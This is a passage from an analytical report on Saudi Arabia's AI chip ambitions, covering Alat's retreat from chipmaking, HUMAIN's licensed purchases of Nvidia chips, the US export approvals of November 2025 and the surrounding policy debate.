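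Midha had said at the launch that Alat would make a semiconductor investment in 2024. According to Martin's sources, Alat tried several times to invest in chipmakers or secure agreements for plants in the kingdom, but lost out to other countries. Governments in Asia, Europe and the United States were trying to build chip factories at home after the pandemic showed how much the world relied on Taiwan. Martin adds that a plant typically costs tens of billions of dollars and often needs large subsidies, which had become harder for Saudi Arabia to afford as oil prices fell and the government cut back its most ambitious projects. The changes came before the Iran war.

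Martin does not mention American pressure over China. People close to a failed programme would have had good reason to bring it up, because it would have shifted some of the blame to Washington. American chip companies may have stayed away partly because of Dahua or Lenovo, but there is no evidence of this. The United States contributed most clearly to the failure by competing for factories.

Alat disputed that it was retreating. A spokesperson confirmed that Muhammad Nasser Aldawood, PIF's head of industrials and mining, had become acting chief executive, and said that the company's "operations, partnerships, and strategic direction remain firmly in place". The statement Martin quotes does not address the chip plans. Alat's assurance is more credible for the rest of the business, since a joint venture between Alat and the German company TK Elevator broke ground on a factory in Dammam in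 June, according to TradeArabia's *TKE Alat breaks ground on Dammam elevator manufacturing plant* (2026).

The move towards data centres matters more for American leverage than Midha's dismissal does. Money that Alat had set aside for making chips will now support a business that depends on US export licences. Saudi Arabia is therefore putting more money where the US has the most leverage, apparently for its own commercial reasons.

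### Would Riyadh leave China if asked?

Other Saudi institutions sent mixed signals in 2024. That autumn Edward Byrne, the new president of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), indicated that the university would put American technology first and cut its ties with China if those ties endangered its access to American chips. GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* explains that KAUST's researchers depend on processors from Nvidia and AMD. Byrne's promise was conditional, like Midha's, but he had much more to lose by displeasing the US government.

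At the end of May 2024, however, about three weeks after Midha's interview, the Financial Times reported that another Saudi fund had invested in Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up trying to rival OpenAI. The fund, Prosperity7, is owned by the state oil company Aramco and was Zhipu's only foreign investor. Al-Monitor (2024) described Saudi Arabia as turning to China while the US slowed its exports of AI chips to the region.

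Schwartz nevertheless predicts that Saudi Arabia "will abandon China when America asks". She argues that Saudi rulers have always put the country's security and prosperity first. Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, dealt with both sides in the Second World War, but he did not support a German-backed coup in Baghdad because his people needed British food. Today the kingdom needs American protection against Iran and wants the best AI, which Schwartz expects to remain American. She also cites G42's sale of its ByteDance stake as a precedent.

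Her legal argument is weaker. She suggests that CFIUS could treat Saudi investments in Chinese AI as a security threat, but the law she quotes covers foreign stakes in American businesses. CFIUS could create problems for PIF's holdings in companies such as Uber and Lucid, but it has no direct power over a Saudi stake in a Beijing start-up.

The evidence since then supports a narrower version of her prediction. In October 2025, while waiting for American chips, the head of HUMAIN promised never to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). But the Washington Institute, a US think tank, finds that Riyadh has deepened its technological ties with China, and that Aramco uses Chinese AI. Saudi organisations seem willing to give up Chinese technology where it threatens their supply of American chips, but elsewhere they have kept working with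 both countries.

Alat's case cannot settle the question, because Schwartz's prediction depends on the US making a request, and no request to Alat is known. Midha justified his preference for the US by calling it "the number one market for AI, chips and semiconductor industry". Schwartz also questions whether Saudi Arabia would still divest if China took that place.

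## HUMAIN: licensed chips for Saudi Arabia and the dispute over selling them

PIF already had a data-centre company, HUMAIN, when Alat began moving resources into data centres. HUMAIN builds AI data centres, rents out computing power and develops its own models, so it needs American chips far more than Alat did. PIF launched it in May 2025, the month President Trump toured the Gulf. The crown prince chairs the company, and Tareq Amin, a former Aramco executive, is its chief executive. Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of HUMAIN on 1 November 2026, leaving PIF with 51 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026).

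### The first American deals

Nvidia was HUMAIN's main supplier from the start. It said HUMAIN would build data centres with up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, using several hundred thousand chips, including 18,000 GB300s in the first phase. HUMAIN also agreed to invest more than $5 billion jointly with Amazon in an "AI Zone", and to spend $10 billion with the chip designer AMD over five years.

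The Amazon deal gives American companies more control than the Nvidia deal. Amazon will run the AI Zone with its own servers and cloud services, while HUMAIN will operate the Nvidia-powered data centres, according to Chavez. Amazon can therefore watch who uses the chips in the AI Zone, but at the Nvidia-powered data centres Washington has to rely on HUMAIN's records and whatever inspections the licence allows.

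When Chavez wrote in October 2025, no export licence for the first 18,000 chips had been made public, but HUMAIN had already started building. According to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025), its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were due to open in the second quarter of 2026 with imported American chips and an initial capacity of up to 100 megawatts each.

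### From withholding chips to promoting them

Under President Biden, G42 broke with Huawei before even Microsoft's data centres in the UAE received American chips, and US officials reportedly told the Saudis to choose between American and Chinese technology. HUMAIN announced its American deals five months before Amin's public promise about Huawei.

The Trump administration wanted to make these sales. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had opposed the rule. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan, then followed it with an executive order to promote exports of the American AI "stack", meaning chips, cloud services and models together.

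Washington kept its conditions, and Chavez notes that the Action Plan also calls for robust enforcement of export controls. But officials now started with a sale they wanted to make and negotiated the safeguards afterwards, which gave a buyer less reason to make large concessions in advance.

### What HUMAIN promised about China

Amin told Bloomberg at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2025 that HUMAIN had given US officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said.

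This was probably much easier for HUMAIN than it had been for G42, which had Huawei equipment to scrap. HUMAIN was five months old and could plan its data centres without Huawei from the beginning. As reported, the promise covers only purchases from one company and does not mention other Chinese suppliers, Chinese AI models or Chinese customers. Amin does not appear to have made any public promise about customers.

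Aramco's arrival as a shareholder exposes a gap in the wording, because HUMAIN could now receive Chinese technology without buying it. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is contributing AI, computing and digital assets as well as about $2.6 billion in cash. Aramco uses Chinese AI, and one of its funds invested in the Chinese start-up Zhipu. There is no evidence that HUMAIN has received Chinese technology this way.

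No public document makes HUMAIN's promise about Huawei binding. G42's agreement with Microsoft provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, but Chavez found no comparable contract for HUMAIN's deals with Amazon or Nvidia. US officials may have written Amin's guarantees into HUMAIN's licence, in which case breaking them would violate US export rules. Even if they didn't, BIS could respond to a breach by refusing the next licence.

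The remote-access rule now governs HUMAIN's dealings with Chinese customers. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security will decide case by case whether HUMAIN may supply them on a significant scale, and data centres must check who owns their customers.

### The approval of 19 November 2025

The Commerce Department approved the first direct sales to HUMAIN and G42 during the crown prince's visit to Washington. He also secured purchases of F-35 fighter jets and an agreement on civil nuclear energy during the visit, according to AFP's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* (2025). Both kinds of help had been part of the pact under discussion in 2024, but it is unclear whether the Saudis promised to limit Chinese technology in return this time.

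The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* permitted each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes this as an allowance of computing power, so HUMAIN could buy more or fewer chips if it chose other models.

Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish them. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests they were not yet final. Outsiders know how much HUMAIN may buy, but not who may use the chips, what HUMAIN must report or whether American inspectors can enter the buildings. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman, who supports the sales, asked the department to publish the requirements and set a timetable for deliveries.

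### How far 35,000 chips would go

On the day of the approval, HUMAIN and Nvidia announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 of Nvidia's latest products over three years. The allowance of 35,000 is about 6 percent of that.

In October 2026 HUMAIN announced a plan for about 27,000 Nvidia chips with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 109 megawatts. That is a little over half the capacity of the first stage at Riyadh and Dammam, and 22 percent of the 500-megawatt data centre that HUMAIN plans to build with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

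The estimate depends on the chip generation. The October plan combines Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which use more power.

| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per chip | Megawatts for 35,000 chips | Share of a 500-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East Institute: 500,000 chips per gigawatt | 2.0 | 70 | 14% |
| October plan, Blackwell phase | 2.3 | 82 | 16% |
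| October plan, both phases | 3.1 | 109 | 22% |
| October plan, Vera Rubin phase | 3.3 | 117 | 23% |

The Blackwell figure is probably the closest estimate for GB300s. On any of these estimates, the approval covers less than a quarter of the chips the xAI site alone would need.

The 6 percent figure is a rougher estimate. Some of the 600,000 chips are for data centres in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, and chips that stay there need no export licence. The allowance is therefore a larger share of the chips HUMAIN has to import. Its share of the planned computing power is smaller, though, because many of the later chips will be more powerful than a GB300.

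### Deliveries and plans in 2026

HUMAIN's first Nvidia shipment arrived within six weeks of the approval. Amin announced it on 29 December 2025 without saying how many chips it contained, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The UAE's ambassador did not confirm G42's first batch until May 2026.

By September 2026 HUMAIN had a cloud service running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with government and business customers. It was also running AMD chips, and Adobe had agreed to move some of its AI work onto HUMAIN's Qualcomm-powered systems (TelecomTV, *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*). Buying from AMD and Qualcomm gives HUMAIN some protection against a shortage of Nvidia chips, but does little to reduce its dependence on Washington because both companies are also American. HUMAIN was also preparing for a possible stock market listing,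 though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) notes that it had set no timetable.

Under the October plan, HUMAIN intends to begin installing about 6,000 Blackwell chips before the end of 2026, followed by about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. Of the 70 megawatts in the second phase, 50 are for an unnamed American customer and 20 for HUMAIN's own cloud, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. HUMAIN did not say whether the 27,000 chips count towards its earlier targets, and it is unclear whether the November 2025 approval covers them.

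HUMAIN is building electricity capacity far ahead of its chip supply. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loans with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. One, of up to $293 million, will pay for chips using about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, will pay for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. In *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that electricity connections will become scarcer than chips. HUMAIN is also betting that Washington will approve the many more licences it would need to fill a gigawatt of data centres with American chips.

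The US has not given Saudi Arabia treatment comparable to what it gave the UAE in July 2026, and the difference also affects American companies. xAI can receive chips in the UAE without a licence, but shipments to its planned Saudi site need one.

### The case for selling

Soliman has made the fullest argument for the sales. In *Realigning US-Saudi relations for the AI era* (2025), published a week before HUMAIN's launch, he argued that restrictions punish American partners and push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. These companies offer complete AI systems without American conditions. He wrote that Washington will lose its influence over how other countries build their AI infrastructure if it has no credible alternative to offer.

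He added in his 2026 memo that the United States needs more computing power than it has at home to stay ahead of China, and that the Gulf can supply some of it. He conceded that the November approvals were small but said they created a legal route for much larger sales. The Commerce Department similarly said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance".

In 2025 Soliman proposed a binding agreement between the US and Saudi governments, under which Saudi Arabia would accept strong export controls and joint oversight of its data centres in return for wider access to American chips. His proposal is close to what Chavez wants and stricter than anything the two governments have published. Much of the disagreement between Soliman and Chavez is about whether to sell chips before those safeguards are in place.

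### The case against, and the replies

Critics' oldest fear is that the technology will be diverted to China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted to slow AI exports to the Gulf after the report that G42 had passed technology to Huawei. HUMAIN has no such record, and Soliman says American companies can serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf in a secure environment approved by the US government. That may be true, but nobody outside the two governments and the companies can check it until the Commerce Department publishes its requirements.

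Chinese companies could also use the chips remotely, since HUMAIN rents out computing power. HUMAIN could pass the threshold in the new BIS rule with a small part of one data centre. Ownership checks should stop a Chinese company that rents under its own name, but they will work less well against one that rents through an intermediary in a third country.

Selling chips to the Gulf also moves computing power abroad, even if China never uses it. American customers are due to get 50 of the 84 megawatts in HUMAIN's October plan, and xAI's Saudi site would be its first large one outside the United States. In a crisis, those companies would depend on data centres that a foreign government controls and that Iran could attack. Soliman replies that the real choice is between more computing power with the Gulf's help and less without it. This is persuasive only if American companies cannot find enough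 power and land at home, and HUMAIN's plans for data centres in the United States suggest they can find some.

The last objection is that Washington may lose leverage after the chips are delivered, since it cannot easily take them back once HUMAIN has installed them. Chavez warned that without good oversight and "sustained U.S. leverage", the Gulf projects could become American "in name only", running on American chips but not serving American interests. Supporters can answer that advanced chips soon fall behind newer ones, a point Soliman makes when he asks for faster deliveries, and that HUMAIN will have to keep seeking more. HUMAIN's known allowance covers only a small part of its plans, which supports that answer for now. The answer would be weaker if Washington approved several hundred thousand chips at once.

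### Could Huawei supply the Gulf instead?

The case for selling is strongest if Huawei would otherwise get the business. Soliman said in May 2025 that Huawei was preparing to test a new AI processor and had found ways around US sanctions by combining several components in one package. But he described the processor as still in early development, and gave no figure for how many Huawei could export. HUMAIN needs several hundred thousand chips, so even a good processor would be little use to it if Huawei couldn't make that many for export.

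Huawei looks unlikely to export large numbers of chips to Saudi Arabia in the near future, because Chinese companies themselves still look for American ones. BIS wrote the remote-access rule because these companies could rent American chips abroad, and in November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies (Arab News, *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026). They would have less reason to look for American chips if Huawei could meet their needs at home. This evidence is indirect, since they may want Nvidia's software or simply a better chip.

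Huawei is a much stronger competitor in networks and cloud services than in AI chips, as its 2024 agreement with the Emirati telecoms company e& showed. Refusing chips to HUMAIN would probably not have led it to fill its data centres with Huawei processors, but it might have led Saudi organisations to rely more on Chinese cloud services and models. That would be a real disadvantage, though a smaller one than supporters of the sales often imply.

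### The chip bills in Congress

In November 2026, some members of Congress who want tighter controls were trying to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence policy bill. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass the three bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for chip controls in the defence bill, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

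The Chip Security Act matters most for HUMAIN. As introduced in 2025, it would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, which would help curb smuggling but not remote access. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China and other adversaries, so it would not directly cover sales to Saudi Arabia.

Turmoil at Nvidia had given the bills' supporters a new argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Soliman told Hancock that Huang's departure would slow the Gulf deals somewhat but not threaten them, because they are based on agreements between governments. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three bills.
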